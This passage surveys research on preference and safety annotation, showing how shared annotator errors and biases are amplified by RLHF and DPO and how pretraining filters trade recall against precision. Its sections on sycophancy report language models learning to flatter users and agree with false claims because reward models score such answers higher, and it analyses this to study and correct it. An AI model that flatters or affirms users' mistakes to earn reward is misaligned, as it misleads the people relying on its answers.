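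The Dawid–Skene method doesn't correct errors that annotators share either, because it assumes that their errors are independent given the true label. If all of them mark every page containing a slur as harmful, the method rates them as accurate. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) makes a similar point about measuring uncertainty by how evenly the votes split, since a unanimous panel gets the same certainty score whether it is right or wrong.

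*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measures how much shared errors matter when models act as judges. Nine models from seven developers, most of them released in 2024 and 2025, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators. Judges with the same error patterns as these models, but who erred independently, would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote. The panel reached 72.0%, hardly better than its best member at 71.8%.

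The models' mistakes had an average correlation of 0.391. By a standard formula, the panel of nine was therefore worth about 2.2 independent votes (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)), compared with 5.8 for human annotators. Weighting the models by accuracy or using Dawid–Skene recovered at most 11% of the shortfall, even when Kohli gave the methods the correct answers. When all nine models chose the same label, it still differed from the human majority's on 29 of 319 items.

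Agreement between annotators is evidence that others following the same guideline would produce the same label, but annotators could all agree on a label that does not capture what the developer meant. To check for this, a team can have someone who knows the purpose of the data read a sample of the labelled items, including those on which every annotator agreed.

### What disagreement can mean

Disagreement between annotators is often easier to notice than a mistake they share, but harder to interpret. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, found three causes of disagreement in one dataset, in which 123 people had judged the same 350 chatbot conversations. The team trained a simple model for each person to predict their "unsafe" labels from features such as "the chatbot changes the subject", then compared the model's rules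 with rules learned from experts' labels.

Annotators were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply, but some wrongly marked a conversation unsafe when the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had responded safely. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reserves the word "error" for labels given for an invalid reason, such as carelessness or misunderstood instructions. Training and clearer instructions can reduce such errors.

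Other annotators had found an ambiguity in the guideline, which did not specify whether changing the subject was an adequate response when a user said something offensive. The experts considered such replies safe, but some annotators thought that letting the remark stand was itself harmful.

The remaining disagreements seemed to reflect different values. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot replied warmly about the wonders of nature and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial annotators tended to call this reply unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. The team doesn't claim that age caused the difference.

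These causes overlap. A new rule that the chatbot must always correct false claims would remove the ambiguity by settling the argument about values in favour of one side. Writing a guideline for a norm therefore involves deciding part of what the norm is.

Harvey and colleagues add that annotators may disagree because an item contains too little information, which no guideline can fix. For example, if the right dose depends on the patient's age and the conversation leaves it out, nobody can tell whether the recommended dose is right. They also suggest giving the same annotator the same item again later, since a considered opinion will probably recur and a careless slip probably won't. Only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in a large archive of language research reported this kind of check.

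Annotators can also discuss why they differ. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, annotators who looked at a colleague's different answer often accepted both answers as correct. Before corrections, all annotators had given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After the team fixed errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, agreement was at least 72% for every question.

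In preference data, errors seem to contribute to a minority of disagreements. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators preferred opposite answers in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. They examined samples of these pairs by hand and often found more than one cause. Differences over answer length played a part in 38% of the sampled pairs from the first dataset and 44% from the second, while factual or other errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%.

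### One label or the whole distribution

When six of ten annotators prefer the answer that corrects the user, a developer can record a single winner or keep the 60–40 split.

The case for a single label is strongest when the developer has already decided on the norm. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) calls this the extension model, in which annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to read. If two out of ten annotators misapply the rule, their votes are not evidence about what the rule should be. The InstructGPT researchers described their work this way, writing that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. A single label also makes sense for questions of fact, where a vote of independent annotators is usually more accurate than one person. Even on contested questions, a model has to choose one response, such as whether to challenge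 the flat-Earth user or leave the claim alone, and majority rule is a familiar way to settle disagreements.

Developers have the strongest reason to keep the distribution of labels when they want to know what people think. If annotators split 60–40 on whether their community would find a joke offensive, recording the split is more accurate than recording only "offensive". Specialists can also disagree on principle. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) traces disagreement among mental health experts to different clinical philosophies and argues that averaging cannot resolve it. Averaging two sound approaches to a patient may produce one that neither expert would use.

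A single label also gives the reward model no information about whether annotators disagreed. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on combined ratings from HelpSteer2. On average, it scored the two answers in a pair 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed and 1.34 points apart when they had strong preferences in opposite directions. Training on every individual rating did not solve the problem. A reward model that predicted a range of scores for each answer was better at identifying the contested pairs.

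But the full distribution of labels preserves mistakes along with opinions. The annotators who judged the user instead of the chatbot would look like a minority with distinctive views on safety. A team should therefore correct errors and fix the guideline before treating the remaining disagreement as information about values.

Coyne recommends dividing a judgement into parts and handling each in the way that suits it. This works well for the norm of telling users when they are wrong. Whether the Earth is flat should get a single label, and so should whether the model should correct a user who says it is, once the developer has adopted the norm. Users reasonably differ on how blunt the correction should be, so the distribution of annotators' labels is worth keeping for that part.

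### Models as annotators

Developers increasingly use a language model to apply the guideline. The prompt contains the definitions, rules and examples, followed by the item, and the model returns a label, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. Developers can first test candidate models on gold labels, as they can with human annotators. *Lost in Localization* (2025) tested six models on 50 examples in Singlish, the English-based everyday language of Singapore, and kept three, which had kappas of 0.68 to 0.72 with the consensus of human experts.

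In constitutional AI, the guideline is a list of principles. A model picks the answer that fits them better, and it can also use them to rewrite answers. Coyne points out that people choose the principles, but the model applies them using the meanings it learned in pretraining.

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled texts for classification tasks from 14 political science studies and gave 13 models the same instructions they followed themselves. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The models also tended to disagree about the same texts that divided the researchers, and clearer instructions increased agreement for both. The researchers conclude that a human label should not automatically take precedence over a model's when the two differ.

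Results for safety labels are more mixed. In *IndicSafe*, GPT-4o's labels had an average kappa of 0.64 with human labels. For *BabelSafe* (2026), people given the relevant safety rule matched model-made labels 81.6% of the time overall, but 72.6% on responses designed to be borderline. Borderline cases matter most for teaching a norm, since a model can often get the obvious ones right without much help.

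An average can also hide low agreement on one category. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a model sorted responses by how they handled a request. It matched one human rater on 35 of the 38 responses the rater labelled as compliance and 18 of the 21 labelled as refusal, but on only 5 of the 27 labelled as "safe help". With only one rater, some of the disagreements could be the rater's mistakes.

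The same team ran the model with three different prompts. The three sets of labels agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.75, but the final labels agreed with the person's at only 0.56. Asking one model several times is a poor substitute for asking several annotators, and Kohli's results suggest that asking different models may not be much better.

Shared errors are a particular problem when the annotator resembles the model being trained. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to respond like it. Suppose the annotator and the new model both learned from web pages the false claim that Russia has the most time zones. When a user repeats the claim, the new model agrees, the annotator labels that answer as better than the correct one, and training can strengthen the mistake. A third model used to check the label may well have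 been trained on the same pages.

Nakamura and colleagues propose running several models and sending people the texts on which the models disagree. This is a good way to find ambiguities in a guideline, but it would miss the time-zone label, because every model agrees on it. Developers who use the method therefore also need people to check a random sample of the unanimous labels, preferably before seeing the models' choices.

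## How annotators' biases reach the model

Suppose annotators compare two replies to a user's business plan. The replies are equally accurate and useful, but one also calls the idea brilliant. Annotators without a bias would choose each reply about half the time. Choosing the flattering one 60% of the time is a mild bias, but a model trained on those choices may end up flattering users almost every time.

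### Noise, bias and annotators' passing states

Random mistakes do not have this effect, because they weaken the preferences in a dataset without adding new ones. Suppose annotators who normally pick the better of two answers 80% of the time get tired and choose at random in a fifth of cases. The better answer then wins 74% of the time (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50%). Random choices between equally good answers still split 50–50.

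Annotator bias adds a preference to the data, and collecting more labels only makes it clearer. A 60–40 preference for flattery could easily be chance in ten comparisons, but it is unmistakable in ten thousand, and a reward model will learn it more accurately from the larger set.

Tiredness can make annotators careless, which adds noise to their labels, or shift their preferences in a consistent direction, which adds bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that stress could also cause a consistent shift. Annotators who read about violence and self-harm for weeks might start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. In one of their illustrations, 20% of labels come from stressed annotators, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. This raises the overall preference for that answer by three percentage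 points, for example from 50% to 53%.

Annotators who work for one contractor under the same conditions may also shift their labels in the same direction, which reduces the number of independent votes, as it did for Kohli's nine models. With a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200, a thousand annotators give about as much information as 48 independent ones. This makes the bias harder to measure, though not larger.

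Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have not tested their hypothesis. The evidence they cite on stress comes mostly from content moderation, with little from people who rank answers. Their most direct prediction is that annotators favour comforting answers more as they see more distressing material. Only organisations with private records on each annotator could test this.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Reward models usually learn from preference pairs through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each answer a reward r, and the chance that annotators prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

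P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 makes it 73%, and a gap of 2 makes it 88%. Training looks for the rewards that make the annotators' recorded choices most probable, which means using the formula in reverse:

r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P))

For the flattering reply, P is 0.6, so the gap is ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The formula has no term for why annotators chose an answer, so the reward model scores the flattering reply about 0.41 higher, just as it would if they had preferred it for being slightly more accurate.

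### How training amplifies the gap

Reinforcement learning then makes high-reward answers more probable. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that the new model does not lose its other abilities in pursuit of reward. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved. A small β means a weak penalty. The best possible solution has a simple form:

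new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

DPO aims at the same solution. The formula implies that training multiplies the odds between two answers to the same prompt by exp(gap / β). With a gap of ln 1.5 and a β of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If a model was equally likely to give either answer before training, it would afterwards give the flattering one about 58 times as often as the other.

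| β | Odds of flattery, starting from even | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 98% |

At a β of 1, the model flatters as often as the annotators chose flattery. A lower β weakens the penalty and amplifies their preference. At a β of 0.1, even the 53% preference in the stress example would become odds of 3.3 to 1. Developers can't solve the problem just by raising β, because that would also weaken the preferences they want, such as the one for accurate answers.

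The result also depends on how often the starting model flatters. At a β of 0.1, a model that initially flattered in 1% of replies would end up doing so in 37%, but one that started at 0.01% would reach only 0.6%. Supervised fine-tuning that almost eliminates flattery therefore gives some protection against biased preference data later.

Real training only approximates this solution, but it can amplify a bias by a similar amount. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, added signatures with different first names to pairs of answers and simulated 60 annotators who tended to favour women's names. If two answers were equally good, an annotator with the average bias would choose the one signed with a woman's name about 73% of the time. After DPO, a small model went from signing with women's names 50% of the time to 96%, and a model with 8 billion parameters went from 47% to 97%.

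Amplification was less predictable with real annotators. In a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons, annotators favoured longer answers and answers with Markdown formatting (such as headings and lists) about equally strongly. DPO made the small model's answers a third longer, an increase of 96 tokens, but hardly changed its use of Markdown, even though its learned preferences had shifted towards formatting. A bias in the labels can therefore affect a model's learned preferences without visibly changing its answers.

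### When agreeing with the user earns more reward

Flattery often takes the form of agreeing with a false claim. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) find that preference training makes this more common roughly when the starting model's agreeing answers earn more reward than its correcting ones. Average rewards determine the effect when training strongly penalises departures from the starting model, but the highest-scoring answers matter most when the penalty is weak.

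In an invented example, a starting model has one way to correct a user and ten equally likely ways to agree. Annotators prefer each of nine agreeing answers to the correction 60% of the time, but prefer the tenth, which is fawning, only 1% of the time. Each of the nine earns 0.41 more reward than the correction and the tenth earns 4.6 less, so the average agreeing answer scores slightly lower than the correction. With an extremely strong penalty for departing from the starting model, training would make agreement slightly rarer. With the penalty's strength, β, set to 0.1, the model would drop the fawning answer, keep the other nine, and multiply its odds of agreeing by about 52.

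Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They added a user's wrong belief or challenge to factual questions, collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with the models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts.

The team then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and rarer on the rest. So the same reward model can teach a model to correct users on some questions and agree with them on others, which is a poor basis for a reliable norm.

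Annotators may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. If shared misconceptions are a major cause, this bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this, but their experiments do not test it.

### Surface features that reward models overvalue

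Flattery is one of several features that can raise an answer's score without making it better. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues studied five of them in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025): length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They had a language model rewrite answers to add one feature at a time and keep the rest the same. In an answer about the health benefits of regular exercise, the jargon version used "hemodynamic homeostasis" instead of healthy blood pressure. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers with and without it, and the team compared the majority choice with those of four reward models and three general-purpose language models acting as judges.

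The models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The reward models disagreed least on lists, around 15% of the time, because people liked lists too. They disagreed over 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness. People chose the flattering version about 50% of the time, and the reward models chose it about as often. The general-purpose models chose it 75–85% of the time, which is a reason for caution when developers use such models as annotators.

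All four reward models were trained on the same public dataset, so the team looked for the features in 2,500 of its training pairs. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. If the answers were otherwise equally good, this small imbalance would become odds of about 6 to 1 in favor of jargon at a β of 0.1.

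In the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices but −0.12 with people's. This fits the explanation that the models learned small imbalances in the training data and relied on them too heavily, but does not prove it, because the team did not retrain the models on data without the imbalances. Other tools can search preference data for such patterns before training.

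Reward models can also favour the writing style of particular language models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured how typical each answer was of ten language models and compared this with the rewards it received. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, with the style of some models. Training on such rewards may teach a model to imitate another model's phrasing.

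Annotators also tend to prefer familiar text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this typicality bias and says it makes models' answers less varied after preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding that supervised fine-tuning preserves variety while DPO reduces it. After such training, repeated answers to a question all had the same meaning for 40–79% of the questions in a truthfulness test. That may be harmless when a question has one right answer, but less so when a user asks for a story.

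### Repairing the training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the imbalance with new training pairs. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon or padding, and rewrote the rejected answer to add it. Each new pair labels the original preferred answer as better than the rewritten one, which gives the reward model more examples in which the answer with the feature is rejected. They then fine-tuned the reward models on a mix of new and ordinary pairs.

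| Feature added to the rejected answer | Change in disagreement with people after the repair |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 percentage points |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| Lists | +4.7 |

The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test hardly changed. Disagreement rose for flattery and lists, which Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute to overcorrection. The original models already chose flattery slightly less often than people did, and lists about as often, so penalising these features moved the models further from human preferences.

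Some developers of recent reward models seem to have overcorrected for length. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, using a short correct answer, a longer version of it and a wrong answer. An older model favoured the longer version. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove length bias from the training data, were more likely to score a wrong answer above a correct one if the correct one was long.

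The same team tried correcting a reward model after training. They computed the average difference between its internal numbers for long and short answers, then removed that component whenever the model scored an answer. This reduced length bias, and similar corrections reduced the penalty for admitting uncertainty. But the method did not work well for flattery. On questions the reward models could answer correctly on their own, they still favoured a user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. Reducing this agreement also made them agree less with users who were right.

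Correcting one bias can also make another worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a penalty for long answers. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training did not reduce accuracy. One plausible reason is that expressions of doubt add length and already tend to lower an answer's reward, so the model can cut them with little loss of reward.

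A multiple-choice test did not reveal the damage, and neither would a test of whether the reward model still favours long answers, because that test uses a fixed set of answers while the newly trained model writes different ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on the fixed set can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifted the bias elsewhere. They recommend training a model with the corrected reward, or at least using that reward to choose among a model's answers, and then measuring correctness, length, confidence and flattery. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed had enough evidence to show that it worked.

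### Correcting for each annotator

Ferrara and colleagues change the training formula instead of the data. They specify a feature, such as a woman's name in the signature, and give each annotator k a bias parameter θₖ. When that annotator judges an answer with the feature, the formula adds θₖ to the answer's reward. Training fits the biases and the language model together, so the bias parameters can account for choices that the model would otherwise learn to imitate. If every θₖ is fixed at zero, the method is ordinary DPO.

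With simulated annotators, the method removed 81–95% of the shift that DPO had caused in the names. On the dataset with real annotators, it removed about half of the extra length, which may be reasonable, since longer answers are sometimes better. At the end, the small model's learned preferences predicted annotators' choices about equally well whether or not the two answers differed in length. This suggests that length no longer had much influence on those preferences.

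Using a single bias parameter for all annotators worked almost as well as using one for each. A language model has no information about which annotator will judge its answer, so it can learn only the bias that annotators share. The individual estimates are more useful for finding biased annotators. In the simulation, they correlated with the true biases at 0.95 and 0.98 for the two features tested.

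A method for addressing disagreement between annotator groups removed only 4–18% of the shift in names, because a bias that every group shares causes no disagreement. An existing length correction, at its published strength, shortened the small model's answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with Markdown formatting to 70%, compared with 62% under DPO. Ferrara and colleagues cite this as another case of one bias replacing another. Their own method also leaves in place any feature that the developer has not named.

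### OpenAI's goblins

A bias that a developer rewards in one situation can also spread to others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced one such bias in ChatGPT. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed it mentioning goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in their investigation. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem alarming.

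The words became much more common with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. A second investigation found that Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response therefore mentioned the word about 78 times as often as any other response.

The instructions explained part of this, but OpenAI suspected that training had made it worse. It used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers written during reinforcement learning, with and without the creature words, on the same tasks. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets examined. Nobody had intended to reward goblins, but the scorer consistently favoured them, which is an annotator bias whether the scores came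 from people's judgements or a model's.

The developers applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as creature words became more common in those answers during training, their use rose by almost the same proportion in answers without the instructions. The company concluded that the habit had spread to those answers too. It did not report a comparison run without the reward, so the evidence is indirect, but later events support the conclusion.

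Developers also reused some of the model's answers as data for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Each generation of models could therefore learn the habit by imitating the previous one, even after the original reward was gone. Something similar may explain other verbal habits. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites researchers who traced a stock story pattern, involving a lighthouse and a character called Elias, to 3,053 stories in another model's post-training data.

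OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. OpenAI therefore added an instruction to Codex to avoid the subject. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction became public before the explanation did. The instruction appeared twice in the prompt and allowed mentions of creatures only where they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

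The investigators could search for "goblin" and count the results. An unwanted habit of agreeing with users could spread in the same way, but no particular word would reveal it, so developers would have to judge each answer against what the user had said.

### Who decides which preferences are biases

To remove a bias, a developer must first decide that a preference is illegitimate. Annotators who choose longer answers may be impressed by padding, or they may want a fuller explanation. If they want the explanation, removing their preference makes the model worse and replaces their judgement with the developer's.

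Preference data can show how annotators differ from each other, but not how much of their shared preference is bias. Suppose two annotators favour warm answers by 0.3 and 0.5 on the reward scale. If warmth is worth nothing, their biases are 0.3 and 0.5. If it is worth 0.4, one annotator undervalues it by 0.1 and the other overvalues it by 0.1. Both explanations predict the same choices. Ferrara and colleagues prove that this ambiguity holds in general. By default, their method keeps a feature such as warmth about as common as it was in the starting model, which may have biases of its own.

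Annotators' apparent preferences may come from the answers they are given to choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that one model's answers overwhelmingly expressed values associated with self-expression. This made people's recorded preferences lean towards self-expression too, since they could only choose from the answers they saw. A developer would be wrong to correct these annotators, because the fault is in the candidate answers.

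One option is to define bias narrowly enough that few people would dispute the definition. Fein and colleagues require only that length not lead a reward model to choose a wrong answer over a right one, without claiming that answers should be short or long. This works for mathematics and factual questions, but it provides no standard for how warm a reply to a grieving user should be.

Another reply is to ask people again, with each feature isolated. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this so that people who chose an answer with jargon were not choosing it for its better content. But the team treated the majority's choice as correct, and majorities may like things that a developer has good reason to discourage.

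A developer who uses ordinary DPO without correction is also deciding which preferences are legitimate, because ordinary DPO is the special case in which every annotator's bias is zero. Ferrara and colleagues recommend that the people affected take part in that decision. They also suggest estimating the shared bias from a small set of judgements by annotators known to be unbiased, though somebody still has to decide who those annotators are.

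In Coyne's extension model, the developer chooses the norm before labelling starts, and annotators only apply it. That choice also affects how to judge a repair. Judged by how well they matched people's preferences, the reward models got worse on flattery after training on the new pairs, because they now chose it even less often than people did. A developer who wants a candid model could reasonably count this as an improvement.

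## Filters and the two kinds of mistake they make

Once developers have decided what counts as a bad example, they need a filter to find the bad ones among billions of documents that nobody will read. The filter can mistakenly keep a harmful document (a miss) or remove a harmless one (a false alarm). Adjusting a given filter to make fewer mistakes of one kind usually leads to more of the other.

### How filters decide

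The simplest filter is a blocklist, which removes every page from a listed web address or all text that contains a listed word. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most developers use simple rules of this kind for pretraining, and these remove only a small amount of harmful content. Such rules take little computing power and are easy to inspect, but they don't account for context. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) ran a published list of hateful terms on ordinary web pages, and one of the five most frequent matches was the phrase "married to".

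A less crude version measures how densely listed terms occur. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried this among other methods to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A long history of the First World War that names a poison gas once would score much lower than a page that names several in every paragraph.

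A small classifier learns from labelled documents instead of using a list of forbidden words. FastText, the common kind that needs the least compute, learns how strongly each word or pair of neighbouring words suggests harm and combines this evidence into a score. It can flag a threatening page that contains no forbidden word, but it captures little of how a whole sentence fits together. A small language model fine-tuned on the same labels processes the words in order, but needs orders of magnitude more compute.

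A developer can also filter documents by putting a written policy in a larger language model's prompt, like the guideline for a model annotator. If the policy explains the difference between reporting hatred and promoting it, the model might keep a history book that quotes a hateful speech. Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted this way, did best on their test documents but was too expensive to run on the whole pretraining corpus.

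They also tested a method that compares an ordinary model's predictions with those of a model fine-tuned on harmful documents. If the fine-tuned model predicted a document's text much better, the document probably resembled the harmful ones. This method needs neither a list nor a policy.

### Recall, precision and the base rate

Recall is the share of harmful documents that a filter removes. Precision is the share of removed documents that were harmful. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless documents that the filter removes. Suppose 0.1% of a billion documents are harmful, and a filter has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

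| | Removed | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950,000 | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990,000 | 989,010,000 | 999,000,000 |

The filter's precision is 950,000 / 10,940,000, or about 8.7%. More than nine in ten of the documents it removes are harmless, even though it classifies about 99% of all documents correctly. Harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so removing 1% of the harmless ones takes out over ten times as many documents as removing 95% of the harmful ones.

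The share of harmful documents before filtering is the base rate. Writing it as π, with R for recall and F for the false-alarm rate:

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

At a base rate of 10%, the same filter would have a precision of about 91%. A test set with many harmful documents can therefore make a filter look far more precise than it will be on the web. Chen and colleagues scored their filters by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R). Their best filter reached 0.96 on documents that language models had written for the test. The filter in the table would score 0.97 on a test set split evenly between harmful and harmless documents, but only 0.16 on the billion documents.

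The share of documents that a filter flags can also be a poor guide to the base rate. The filter in the table flags about 1.1% of the documents, although only 0.1% are harmful. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) scored about 500 million documents with a classifier from the *Safety Pretraining* project and treated those rated 3 or higher on a 0-to-5 scale as harmful. These documents made up 5.5% of the tokens, but that figure alone does not show how many of them were really harmful.

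Precision can be high for a rare fault if the false-alarm rate is low enough. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a detector for scanned pages on which the text-recognition model got stuck repeating itself. It caught 92.0% of these pages and wrongly flagged only 0.06% of clean ones, for a precision of 89.5%. By the formula above, roughly one page in 180 must have had the fault. If only one page in a thousand had had it, precision would have been about 61%. Repetition is also much easier for software to recognise than harmful text is.

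A random sample would have contained too few of these pages to measure recall, so the Beam team oversampled pages that were likely to have the fault and gave each of them less weight in the results to compensate. For example, if a type of page is ten times as common in the test set as in the corpus, each page of that type gets a weight of one tenth.

Developers who skip this step may have no estimate of what their filter misses, since the filter marks the missed documents as clean. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, makes the same point about a training set with "0%" unsafe images. The figure means only that the labeller used to build the set marked none of its images as unsafe.

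### Choosing a threshold

Most classifiers give each document a score, and the developer removes documents that score above a chosen threshold. The table below compares three thresholds on the same billion documents, using invented error rates. The middle row is the filter from the previous example.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Harmful documents kept | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
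|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 10,000 | 49,950,000 | 1.9% |
| Middle | 95% | 1% | 50,000 | 9,990,000 | 8.7% |
| High | 60% | 0.05% | 400,000 | 499,500 | 55% |

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one removes another 40,000 harmful documents and about 40 million harmless ones. This is worthwhile only if keeping a harmful document does at least about a thousand times as much damage as losing a harmless one. That might be true for working instructions for a weapon, but it seems unlikely for a rude forum post.

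OpenAI chose high recall for its DALL·E 2 filters in 2022. DALL·E 2 is an image generator trained on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company cared more about removing all the violent and sexual images than about keeping all the good ones, because it could teach the model new things later but would struggle to make it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of those images did not violate OpenAI's policy.

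A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake at once. To reduce false alarms, OpenAI set a very low threshold for flagging images, had people label the flagged images, and trained the classifier on the results. Most of these images were harmless, so they gave the classifier examples of its false alarms. This step could not find the harmful images that the classifier missed, so the company also trained hundreds of versions of it on different parts of the labelled data and noted which harmful images they tended to misclassify as harmless. It then searched the unlabelled collection for similar images and had people label those too.

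### Two-stage filters

A developer who lacks the compute to run a large model on every document can use a simpler filter to choose which documents the large model reads. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes such a pipeline for text related to biological weapons. Documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist of about 6,000 went on to a classifier, and the rest, around 90% of more than 400 million documents, were cleared. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

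When a filter has two stages, the first can have a low threshold, because a false alarm only leads to a second check. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives this reason for using two stages to monitor conversations with the company's chatbot. With a single stage, a false alarm would mean refusing a legitimate request.

Suppose the filter with 95% recall is the first stage, and a larger model then checks the 10.94 million documents it flags, about 1% of the collection. The larger model correctly flags 90% of the harmful documents it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The developer removes only the documents that both stages flag, which are 855,000 harmful ones and 99,900 harmless ones. Precision rises from 8.7% to about 90%, but recall falls to 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, and the number of harmful documents left in the data almost triples, from 50,000 to 145,000.

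Even this calculation is optimistic, because the harmless documents that reach the second stage are those most easily mistaken for harmful ones. A larger model that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary web pages may well flag far more than 1% of harmless articles about chemical warfare.

Chen and colleagues combined their small fine-tuned classifier with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a two-step filter, with disappointing results. A model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on questions about dangerous weapons than one trained on unfiltered data, whereas filtering with the small classifier alone lowered the score. The team suggests that real web pages may have differed from the model-written documents on which Claude had done well. They also suggest that the line between harmful and harmless text may have been too subtle to describe in a prompt, while the small classifier could learn it from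 labelled examples.

### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely calculate recall or precision for a commercial model's filters. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and their datasets to see how developers remove harmful text. Some developers used blocklists or classifiers, while others took text only from established sources such as Wikipedia or from links that Reddit users had upvoted. Others involved people in choosing sources, or wrote only that they had filtered according to their own safety policy. For ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, they found no mention of a strategy for filtering harmful text.

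Teams also disclose less about their filtering than they used to. Some earlier teams published their filters and data, and one released its corpus in both filtered and unfiltered versions. Stranisci and Hardmeier find that most recent reports describe filtering only in generic terms, with exceptions such as the open dataset Dolma.

The Beam report, from November 2026, gives much more detail about filtering for quality than about filtering for harm. Its one paragraph on filtering harmful text says that the team filtered out sexual content and scrubbed sensitive personal information. The report gives no recall or precision for these filters and leaves tailored detection of individual harms to future work.

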